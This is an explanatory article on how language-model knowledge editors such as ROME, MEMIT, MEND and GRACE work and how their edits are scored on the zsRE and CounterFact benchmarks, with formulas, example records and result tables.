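# How edits to a language model's knowledge are tested: rewording, locality, ripple effects and repeated edits

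## What a knowledge edit is and how a model is edited

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing what a trained language model answers about one fact without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it learns facts as a by-product. These facts are spread over the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so an engineer can't correct a wrong fact as they would an entry in a database.

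Language models get some facts wrong, and other facts go out of date. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) shows a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a model trained in 2019 might still give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Retraining on corrected text would fix either kind of error, but it is too expensive for correcting a single fact. According to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), training LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost more than $2.4 million.

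Other researchers edit models to learn where facts are stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents its editor, ROME, as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. This aim partly explains why so many test edits insert false statements. A model is unlikely to have read during training that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so if it gives that answer after the edit, the edit is the likely cause.

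### The triple and the edit

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To check whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and see whether the model completes it with the object. An edit is a requested change to the object of one triple, here from Paris (the old answer) to Rome (the new answer). An editor is a method that carries out such requests.

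An edit should also leave the rest of the model alone, and it is surprisingly hard to define "the rest". De Cao and colleagues take a model f with weights θ, an input x, the present answer y and a wanted answer a. They look for new weights θ′ under which the model answers a to x, and to rewordings of x, while all its other predictions stay the same. Read literally, this forbids too much. A model that puts the tower in Rome should also stop putting it in France. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, write the goal with an explicit scope X instead:

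f_new(x) = the new answer, if x lies in X
f_new(x) = f_old(x), otherwise

The formula is simple, but X is hard to specify because nobody has a complete list of the facts that would change if a tower were moved.

### Four questions to ask afterwards

Testers therefore sample from both sides of the boundary. For the Eiffel Tower the samples look like this:

| Question | Before the edit | Right answer after it | What it tests |
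|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Paris | Rome | Efficacy: the prompt used for the edit |
| "Which city do you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | Paris | Rome | Paraphrase generalization: a rewording |
| "In which city is the Louvre?" | Paris | Paris | Locality: a fact that should stay |
| "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" | France | Italy | Ripple effect: a fact that should change as a consequence |

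The Louvre is a deliberately hard test because it shares both the relation and the old answer with the edited fact. A prompt like this is called a neighbourhood prompt. An imprecise edit is more likely to change its answer than the answer to an unrelated question, such as one about football.

Researchers don't always clearly separate rewordings of an edited fact from its consequences. On the project page for ROME, Meng and colleagues show an edited version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower from Berlin, the model treats the tower as being in Rome, and when asked what is nearby, it suggests Roman sights. They count both answers as generalization, though each requires a further fact about Rome. Both are showcase examples, with no success rate given. Meng and colleagues also found that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so "The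 Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### Competing names for the same measures

Papers use different names for the first three tests, and sometimes the same name for different things. In what follows, each has one name:

| Term | Other names in use |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | reliability, success rate, edit success |
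| Paraphrase generalization | generality, generalizability, consistency, equivalence accuracy |
| Locality | specificity, retain accuracy |

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives reliability, locality and generalizability as the three standard criteria, while *ALOE* (2026) uses efficacy, generalization and locality.

A few of the synonyms are misleading. De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" to mean changing the fact *and* leaving other facts alone, so it combines efficacy with locality. They use "generality" to mean the ability to edit a model that was not specially prepared for editing. "Edit success" in Mitchell and colleagues averages results on the edited prompt and its rewordings, so a high value is stronger evidence than a high efficacy score alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement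 Learning* (2026) counts questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact under generality, so a single score covers both ripple effects and paraphrases.

### The models under test

The first tests of this kind used models that few people would now call chatbots. De Cao and colleagues edited a BERT model that classified claims as true or false and a BART model that they had trained to answer questions. BART and the similar T5 are encoder-decoder models. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the entire question, and each token can draw on every other. The other half, the decoder, then writes the answer. GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only models, which have a single stack of layers that processes the question and answer as one text. Each token draws only on the tokens before it.

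ROME, tested on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, made decoder-only models the field's main focus. Four years later, *ALOE* compared editors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Most editors need access to a model's weights or internal activations, so the tests use open models, usually fairly small ones. The editors have changed less than the models. ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE, all described below, are four of the five established methods in *ALOE*'s comparison.

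### Fine-tuning

The simplest way to edit a model is to train it further. Fine-tuning on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome" adjusts the weights step by step until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. The model may overfit, either learning the sentence without the fact or answering "Rome" to unrelated questions. Constrained fine-tuning keeps each weight within a small distance ε of its original value. In the version that Meng and colleagues tested, ε was 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J, and after each step the procedure reset any weight beyond the limit to the limit. De Cao and colleagues object that this is the wrong thing to limit, because a network is highly non-linear and a tiny change in its weights can still change many of its answers.

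### Hypernetworks

Their alternative, KnowledgeEditor, limits how much the model's other answers change. It is a hypernetwork, a second neural network that outputs a change to the first network's weights. Its inputs are the question, the old and new answers, and the gradient (the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push each weight). It is trained to make the model give the new answer to the question and its rewordings, while keeping the model's output probabilities for other questions within a set margin of the originals. The margin tightens as training succeeds. On BERT and BART, the edits tended to carry over to rewordings.

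MEND, an editor by Mitchell and colleagues, also starts from the fine-tuning gradient and learns to transform it into a more targeted update. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to take as input. MEND instead works on two vectors of 10,000 numbers each, whose product is the gradient for a single token. This let the group train an editor for models of more than 10 billion parameters on one graphics processor in under a day. Once trained, a hypernetwork makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, against roughly two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL. Unlike ROME, it must first be trained on a collection of example edits.

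### ROME and MEMIT

Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the model retrieves a fact, then use a formula to change the weights there. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought that answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the influential early states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower", in this case). Most of the effect there came from the MLP layers, the part of each transformer block that processes each token's state separately.

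ROME treats such a layer as a key-value memory. The first half of the layer turns the incoming state into a vector k, the key. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce another vector, the value Wk. In this view, the key represents the subject and the value holds the information the layer adds about it. An edit takes three steps and changes W so that the same key returns a new value.

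1. To find the key k, the editor runs the name "Eiffel Tower" through the model after a set of short random texts, reads the vector at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average.
2. To find the new value v, it searches by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model say "Rome" when it stands in for the layer's output. A second term penalizes changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
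3. It then changes W so that k returns v:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. It records which directions are common among keys. Nobody has the full list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces while reading Wikipedia. Λ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one, divided by a number that sets the scale:

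Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. If W is the matrix that best maps the existing keys K to their values V, then WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix Ŵ is the best matrix that also satisfies Ŵk = v exactly, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The update is called rank-one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

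Multiplying Ŵ by k confirms that the result is v. The more interesting case is some other key k′, for the Louvre say. Its output shifts by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The Louvre therefore receives part of the tower's change, and how much depends on how far the two keys overlap after C down-weights the directions that keys have in common. If they don't overlap, the edit doesn't affect the Louvre through this layer. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours like the Louvre for their locality test because they expected related subjects to have similar internal representations and so to be most affected.

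In a decoder-only model, a token's state cannot depend on later words, so the state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" cannot reflect that the prompt is about location. The key therefore represents the tower in general, and the new value has to encode the tower's location as Rome along with everything else the layer supplied about the tower.

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands in a single update. The main change, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, is that MEMIT no longer requires each key to return its new value exactly. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together, and this has a direct solution for a whole batch:

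Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the edited subjects, R holds the differences between the wanted and current values, and C₀ is the estimate of the old keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single layer changes much. The requests in a batch must not conflict, so one batch cannot place the tower in both Rome and Madrid. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that both methods damage the model over long runs of separate edits.

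### Added memory modules

Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and store edits separately. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key (the internal state that the edited question produced), a value trained to yield the new answer, and a radius. When a new question produces a state within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's normal output; otherwise the model runs as before. A wider radius applies the edit to more rewordings of the Eiffel Tower question, but also to more unrelated questions. If two entries with different answers would cover overlapping regions, GRACE shrinks their radii to prevent the overlap.

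WISE copies the value matrix of one MLP layer in the later part of the network and trains the edits into the copy. For every question, a router measures how differently the copy and the original would respond. The model uses the copy if this difference exceeds the smallest one seen among the edited questions, and otherwise uses the original. Wang and colleagues designed WISE partly because, in their tests, GRACE retained its edits and left other facts unchanged but generalized poorly to reworded questions.

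### In-context editing

The last family, in-context editing, puts the new fact into the prompt before the question and leaves the model itself unchanged. In its simplest form, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses, the prompt is just the new fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", followed by the user's question. The edit lasts only as long as that sentence stays in the prompt.

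A method called IKE adds 32 worked examples to the prompt to show the model when to apply the new fact and when to ignore it. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) measured the effect of these examples in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*. On Llama-3-8B, stating the new fact without examples was enough for perfect efficacy, but the model then preferred the correct answer on only 49% of neighbourhood prompts, down from 89% with no edit. With the IKE examples, it preferred the correct answer on 84%. The examples make the prompt long, about 959 tokens on average with Qwen2.5-7B, and someone has to write new ones for every fact. Youssef and colleagues replaced them with a few specially trained marker tokens around the new fact, which cut the prompt to about 58 tokens. This method matched or slightly beat IKE's overall score on all four models they tested.

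## How the zsRE and CounterFact tests are built and scored

Researchers usually test these editors on two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Both pair each edit with at least one rewording and at least one question whose answer should stay the same. They differ in where the new answers come from and in what counts as a pass, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### zsRE, a reading test reused for editing

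The name zsRE is short for zero-shot relation extraction. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues built the dataset to train systems that extract facts from text. Given a sentence about Albert Einstein and the question "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?", such a system has to mark the answer in the sentence.

To keep costs down, Levy and colleagues collected questions for each relation rather than each fact. Crowd workers saw four sentences with the subject replaced by an X and the answer underlined, and wrote questions about X that the underlined words would answer. In a second round, workers tried to answer the questions from new sentences, and templates that failed too often were discarded. The process cost about $1,250 and left 1,192 question templates for 120 relations. Filling them with names from Wikidata, a public database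 of facts, produced more than 30 million examples.

Several questions for the same relation are just what a test of rewording needs, and De Cao and colleagues chose the dataset in 2021 for that reason. They dropped the sentences, so that the model had to answer from memory. They also made further rewordings by back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. Mitchell and colleagues then added an unrelated question, drawn at random, to each record. A record in the version that Meng and colleagues used looks like this:

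| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question for the edit | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" |
| New answer | 1958 |
| Rewording | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" |
| Unrelated question | "When did the wave hill walk off end" |
| Answer to the unrelated question | 16 August 1975 |

De Cao and colleagues suspected that some of their machine-made paraphrases were not fluent or changed the meaning of the original.

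### Where the new answers come from

An edit needs a new answer, but the original dataset contains only true ones. De Cao and colleagues generated new ones with the model they were about to edit. They used beam search, which builds several answers in parallel, token by token, and keeps the most probable few at each step. They excluded the top answer and used the lower-ranked ones. For example, if a model's ranked answers for the location of the Eiffel Tower were Paris, Lyon and Marseille, the edits would change the answer to Lyon or Marseille.

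They did this to get answers that were already probable under the model. Mitchell and colleagues sampled new answers from the top predictions of a BART model, also because they wanted plausible answers that resemble the corrections people make in practice. This makes some sense, because the model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia may well have had Windhoek among its less probable answers.

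But it also makes the edits easy. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 50%, Lyon 20% and Rome 0.01%. To make Lyon as likely as Paris, an editor must multiply the ratio of Lyon's probability to Paris's by 2.5. For Rome, the factor is 5,000. Meng and colleagues credit Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, 2021) with observing that this makes the standard tests understate how hard editing is.

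Early results fit that objection. Mitchell and colleagues compared five editors on a small BART model, and all had an edit success between 0.89 and 0.99. Plain fine-tuning reached 0.96. The dataset could still expose an editor that barely worked. On T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor scored 0.04 and MEND scored 0.89, but fine-tuning was still close behind MEND at 0.87.

Meng and colleagues changed the answers again so that every new answer is the true one, as with the Panzer 58. An edit in their version therefore either adds a fact the model lacks or repeats one it already has.

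### How zsRE is scored

The basic score is top-1 accuracy. An edit passes if the new answer is the most probable of all possible answers. In the formula of Mitchell and colleagues, edit success is the average, over the edited question and its rewordings, of

1[ argmax_y P(y | x) = new answer ]

Here x is the question, argmax_y is the answer y with the highest probability, and the bracket equals 1 if that is the new answer and 0 otherwise. Meng and colleagues report scores for the edited question (efficacy) and the rewording separately. On 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 99.8% for ROME, 99.6% for fine-tuning and 99.4% for MEND trained on zsRE. Constrained fine-tuning reached 92.3%, and MEND and KnowledgeEditor without training on zsRE scored lowest, at 75.9% and 65.5%. On rewordings, ROME did well but scored below the two hypernetworks trained on zsRE.

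These scores should be compared with those of the unedited model. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the "new" answer to 22.2% of the questions, since the answers are true and the model knew some of them. The locality score was between 23% and 25% for every editor, close to the unedited model's 24.2%. These scores are low because Meng and colleagues count correct answers to the unrelated question, and GPT-2 XL rarely knows them. They also found that the score detects damage poorly, because a randomly drawn question seldom has anything to do with the edit. De Cao and colleagues had instead counted the share of answers that stayed the same, right or wrong, and KnowledgeEditor scored 98.7% by that measure.

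Some papers give partial credit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) computes the proportion of the answer's tokens that the model ranks as most probable. If the model ranks three of an answer's four tokens first, the record scores 0.75, whereas a test of the whole answer would give 0. Papers usually compute this proportion with teacher forcing, which means they give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each token.

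zsRE's prompts are also questions, while the models tested are often base models, which have learned to continue text rather than answer questions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* suggests that an edit in question form may partly teach the model how to respond to questions. The paper tests this by editing GPT-2 XL with ROME in question form and then prompting for the same fact with an unfinished sentence. In 70% of the cases where the edit had succeeded, the model did not give the new fact. For example, one edit set the answer to "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?" to 1904, but the model failed to give that year after "Martha Neumark was born on". These failures could also occur because ROME generalizes badly to new wordings, so the result doesn't prove the paper's explanation, but it does show that passing zsRE can depend on the form of the prompt.

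### How a CounterFact record is built

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to distinguish a real change in a fact from a superficial change in the model's choice of words. Its prompts are unfinished sentences and its new answers are false. They started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several handwritten prompt templates per relation. They kept each fact's subject and relation but swapped its object for one from another ParaRel fact with the same relation, so one city replaces another. One template supplied the prompt for the edit, and two others supplied the rewordings.

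For the neighbourhood prompts they queried Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and the old answer, and sampled ten prompts about them. They illustrate the step with the Eiffel Tower, whose neighbours include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. A full record for the tower would look roughly like this:

| Part | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | 1 | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of": Paris → Rome |
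| Rewordings | 2 | "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" |
| Neighbourhood prompts | 10 | "The Louvre is located in the city of" |
| Generation prompts | 3 | "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by restaurants including" |

The generation prompts test the fact indirectly. The model picks its words partly at random, so it writes several passages from each prompt. A passage about Roman restaurants would suggest that the model has learned of the move.

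The finished CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects. It averages about 645 records per relation, which implies roughly 34 relations, compared with 120 in the original zsRE. The records can be less varied than these counts suggest. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one rewording is "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in". Two of its ten neighbourhood prompts are about the same bank.

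### Scores that compare two answers

On CounterFact, a pass does not require the new answer to be the most probable one. It only has to beat the old answer. Meng and colleagues define three scores this way:

- Efficacy score (ES): the share of edit prompts on which P(new answer) > P(old answer).
- Paraphrase score (PS): the share of rewordings on which P(new answer) > P(old answer).
- Neighbourhood score (NS): the share of neighbourhood prompts on which P(old answer) > P(new answer).

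The inequality reverses for neighbours because the Louvre should stay in Paris. Each score also has a magnitude, the average gap between the two probabilities. The efficacy magnitude (EM) and paraphrase magnitude (PM) are the mean of P(new answer) − P(old answer), and the neighbourhood magnitude (NM) is the mean of P(old answer) − P(new answer). If an edit leaves Rome at 60% and Paris at 10%, the record counts as one pass in the efficacy score and contributes a gap of 50 percentage points to the EM.

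Two more scores describe the text that the edited model writes. Fluency is meant to catch repetition. It is a weighted average of the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, where the entropy is

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

and f(k) is the frequency of sequence k as a share of all such sequences in the text. A model that writes only "Rome Rome Rome Rome" produces a single two-word sequence with f = 1, so the entropy is 0. A text with 64 different two-word sequences, each appearing once, has an entropy of 6. The published values are around 620 for normal text, apparently the entropy multiplied by 100.

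The consistency score compares the model's passages about the subject with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property, which for the tower means things in Rome. Meng and colleagues turn each text into a list of TF-IDF word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in that text and rare elsewhere, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. This compares only vocabulary, so a passage denying that the tower was anywhere near the Colosseum could still score well because it would share many words with articles about Rome.

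### The harmonic mean

An editor can do well on two of the three comparison scores by doing badly on the third. If it made the model answer "Rome" to every question about a city, it would pass every edit prompt and rewording and fail every neighbour. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three with a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

For ROME on GPT-2 XL the scores were 100, 96.4 and 75.4:

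3 / (1/100 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 89.2

For a MEND trained on CounterFact they were 100, 97.0 and 5.5:

3 / (1/100 + 1/97.0 + 1/5.5) = 14.8

The published figure is 14.9, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded scores. A plain average would give this editor 67.5, because two near-perfect scores would make up for the very low score on neighbours. In the harmonic mean, the term 1/5.5 is so much larger than the other two that it largely determines the result. The version of MEND not trained on CounterFact had far more even scores (99.1, 65.4 and 37.9). Its plain average would also be 67.5, but its harmonic mean is 57.9, compared with 14.9 for the first editor.

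### The results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL, making each edit on its own. "CF" marks a hypernetwork trained on CounterFact. The Knowledge Neurons editor looks for the few neurons tied to a fact and alters the weights attached to them.

| Editor (GPT-2 XL) | ES | PS | NS | S | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
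| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor-CF | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
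| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

In the row without an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of the edit prompts, so the false answers are "low probability" only on the whole. Its starting score on zsRE is coincidentally also 22.2%, but that score measures correct answers. The unedited model also favoured the false answer for about a fifth of the neighbours, so the practical ceiling for the neighbourhood score is near 78, and ROME's 75.4 is a loss of under three points.

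Every editor except ROME showed at least one of two failures. The first is overfitting, where the model learns the edited statement but doesn't apply the change to rewordings. Constrained fine-tuning is the clearest case, scoring 99.1 on the edit prompt and 48.7 on rewordings. The second, which Meng and colleagues call underfitting, is that the model also gives the new answer for other subjects. Plain fine-tuning does this. They found both failures in KnowledgeEditor and MEND, while Knowledge Neurons rarely made the edit at all. The harmonic mean doesn't distinguish the two failures, since plain and constrained fine-tuning score within two points of each other despite failing in opposite ways.

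One edit in the text samples changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With MEND, the edited model described Curie as working in medicine or in physics depending on the wording of the prompt, and it also called Robert Millikan, another physicist, a medical scientist. With KnowledgeEditor, it wrote "medicine medicine medicine". With ROME, it called Curie a physician in every sample and still called Millikan an astronomer, as the unedited model wrongly had.

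The two hypernetworks trained on CounterFact scored below the unedited model, probably because of how they were trained. MEND is trained to preserve other answers using randomly drawn examples, which are almost always unrelated to the edit, so it doesn't learn to keep the Louvre's location unchanged when an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's.

The top methods ranked in the same order on GPT-J, which was tested on 2,000 records. ROME reached an S of 91.5, constrained fine-tuning 68.7 and MEND 63.2. Plain fine-tuning fell to 25.5 because it made the model prefer the new answer on nearly 90% of neighbourhood prompts.

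Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare passages from GPT-2 XL after 50 different edits. When judging which passage was more consistent with the new fact, the volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as constrained fine-tuning's, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. The fluency score had shown no such difference (621.9 against 621.4), so it misses defects that people notice.

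### Passing when neither answer is likely

A comparison score ignores every answer except the old one and the new one. The invented probabilities below illustrate this. The last two columns give the result under each rule, where "top-1" requires the most likely answer to be Rome for the tower and Paris for the Louvre.

| Prompt and state of the model | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Most likely answer | Comparison | Top-1 |
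|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, strong edit | 90% | 2% | Rome | pass | pass |
| Eiffel Tower, weak edit | 3% | 2% | London (40%) | pass | fail |
| Louvre, before the edit | 1% | 70% | Paris | pass | pass |
| Louvre, after a damaging edit | 1% | 2% | London (40%) | pass | fail |

After the weak edit, the model would answer that the tower is in London, yet the record counts as a success. The Louvre row is worse because the model has almost lost the fact, but the neighbourhood score is unchanged. Top-1 accuracy detects both problems. It is stricter because an answer that beats all others also beats the one it replaced. The magnitude would also help, since it is 88 points for the strong edit and 1 point for the weak one.

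The measured margins suggest that narrow passes are common. The unedited GPT-2 XL passed 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts, but the old answer led by only 5.0 points on average. KnowledgeEditor passed 75.4% of rewordings, with the new answer leading by an average of 14.6 points. ROME's average lead on rewordings was 62.7 points, so its paraphrase score depends much less on narrow passes.

A model whose probabilities for Rome and Paris bore no relation to the question would still pass about half the comparisons. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) reports almost exactly this for ROME after 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, with scores of 51.7 for efficacy, 49.1 for rewordings and 50.9 for neighbours. The harmonic mean of those scores is about 50.5, well above the intact model's 30.5. The edited model's consistency score was 1.1, which indicates that its text had little to do with the facts.

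### The versions in use since

Both datasets were still standard in 2026. Liu and colleagues test their editor on both, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The procedure comes from *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced an editor based on MEMIT with stronger protection for old facts. The scores have the same names as in 2022, but they are now measured after thousands of edits to the same model.

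On CounterFact with Llama 3, the four best efficacy scores that Liu and colleagues report all lie between 99.4 and 100, which leaves little room for improvement. Interpreting zsRE scores requires the unedited model's score as a baseline. Liu and colleagues' own editor scores 33.1 for locality on zsRE, far below its 78.8 on CounterFact, but *AlphaEdit* reports only 31.9 for the unedited Llama 3 on zsRE. *AlphaEdit* also reports a zsRE efficacy of 34.6 for Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, which is lower than the unedited model's 37.0.

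The edits in zsRE may be true or false, depending on the paper. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* uses correct answers, as did Meng and colleagues. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes alternatives sampled from a BART model, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) describes the entries as counterfactual. *O-Edit* (2024) uses the version included in EasyEdit, a software package for running editors. The old objection also applies differently when the alternatives come from BART and the model under test is a Llama, since an answer that is likely under BART need not be likely under Llama.

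Scores on zsRE before any edit vary between papers. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.0, compared with 37.0 for Llama 3 in *AlphaEdit*. Differences in the model, the choice of answers and the grading could each explain part of the gap. The 2025 paper also pairs zsRE with a different set of false facts, drawn from Wikidata, and adds a fourth score, portability, which measures whether an edit carries over to related questions.

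Liu and colleagues found a difference between the datasets that is not visible in the scores. An editor like MEMIT plans a change for each fact, but the terms that protect old facts reduce how much of that change reaches the weights. In their simplified model of a single edit, the fraction that reaches the weights is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ measures how strongly the fact's key interacts with the protective terms. They computed ρ for 500 requests. On CounterFact, the value at the 95th percentile was four to five times the value at the 5th, and on zsRE it was up to 48.9 times. A single setting for how cautiously to edit can therefore suit most CounterFact requests but be badly wrong for many zsRE requests.

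## Whether an edit holds when the question is reworded

An edit that works for only one wording is of little use, because users may ask about the Eiffel Tower in many ways. De Cao and colleagues included reworded inputs in their 2021 tests, which compared their editor, KnowledgeEditor, with ordinary fine-tuning.

### The KnowledgeEditor study

They edited two small models. One was a BERT model with 110 million parameters, trained on FEVER, a collection of factual claims labelled true or false. It classified 77.1% of the claims correctly, and each edit flipped its classification of one claim. The other was a BART model with 139 million parameters, trained to answer zsRE questions. It answered only 22.1% of them exactly right, and each edit replaced its answer to one question with an answer it had ranked lower.

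Besides efficacy, paraphrase generalization and locality, De Cao and colleagues measured performance deterioration:

1 − (accuracy after the edit / accuracy before it)

Deterioration is the least sensitive of the four measures because it doesn't count a wrong answer that changes to a different wrong answer. Fine-tuning all of BART's layers changed about a third of its other answers, but deterioration was only 4.5%.

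FEVER has no rewordings, and zsRE has human-written ones for only about 30% of its questions. De Cao and colleagues therefore generated more by translating inputs into German and back, which gave 25 candidates per input. They dropped every candidate on which the unedited model's answer differed from its answer to the original. This removes many bad translations, but also good rewordings that the model already answered differently.

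All figures below are percentages. "Success" means efficacy, and "answers kept" means locality. The BART rewordings column lists the score on machine-made rewordings first, then the score on human ones.

| Editor | BERT: success | BERT: rewordings | BERT: answers kept | BART: success | BART: rewordings | BART: answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 42.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 89.9 / 93.6 | 91.4 |
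| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 95.6 | 87.0 | 100 | 97.8 / 98.8 | 67.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 40.3 | 99.4 | 81.4 | 72.6 / 78.2 | 92.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 76.4 / 79.4 | 95.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 / 92.1 | 98.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on rewordings | 98.5 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 / 94.5 | 98.6 |
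| KnowledgeEditor, limiting weights instead of answers | 99.1 | 99.0 | 45.1 | 99.1 | 97.2 / 99.2 | 46.7 |

Fine-tuning BERT's first layer flipped the verdict on every edited claim but on only 42% of the rewordings. Fine-tuning all layers flipped the verdict on 96% of the rewordings but also changed 13% of the other verdicts. The 42% may be low partly because fine-tuning stopped as soon as the verdict on the edited claim flipped, which could leave that claim barely past the threshold and its rewordings just short of it.

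With BART, edits made by fine-tuning one layer carried over to rewordings much better, but they also changed more of the other answers. De Cao and colleagues attribute the side effects to the output format. A small change in the weights can reorder a model's top-ranked written answers, whereas a true-or-false verdict changes only if its probability crosses 50%. This sensitivity would also help an edit spread to rewordings, since the new answer was already among BART's likely ones.

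The last row shows why a paraphrase score can mislead on its own. This version of KnowledgeEditor limited the size of the weight change but not how far other answers could move. Its edits to BERT held on 99% of rewordings but preserved only 45% of the other verdicts. An editor that pushed every claim towards the new verdict would score about the same, since roughly half of all claims would have had that verdict anyway.

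### Training on rewordings, and human against machine wording

De Cao and colleagues trained the standard KnowledgeEditor using only the original wording. In a second version, they also penalized the editor during training when the edited model failed on back-translated rewordings. The editor still received only the original wording when it made an edit, so any improvement had to come from what it had learned about editing in general.

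On BERT, the score on rewordings rose from 82.7% to 95.3%. On BART, it rose from 86.5% to 91.2% for rewordings made by machine back-translation and from 92.1% to 94.5% for human ones. De Cao and colleagues describe the improvements as more than 70% and more than 30%, which match the reductions in errors rather than the gains in percentage points. For instance, BERT's error rate fell from 17.3% to 4.7%, a cut of about 73%. BART gained fewer points on human rewordings, which suggests that part of the benefit was specific to back-translated text, though the human score also had less room to improve.

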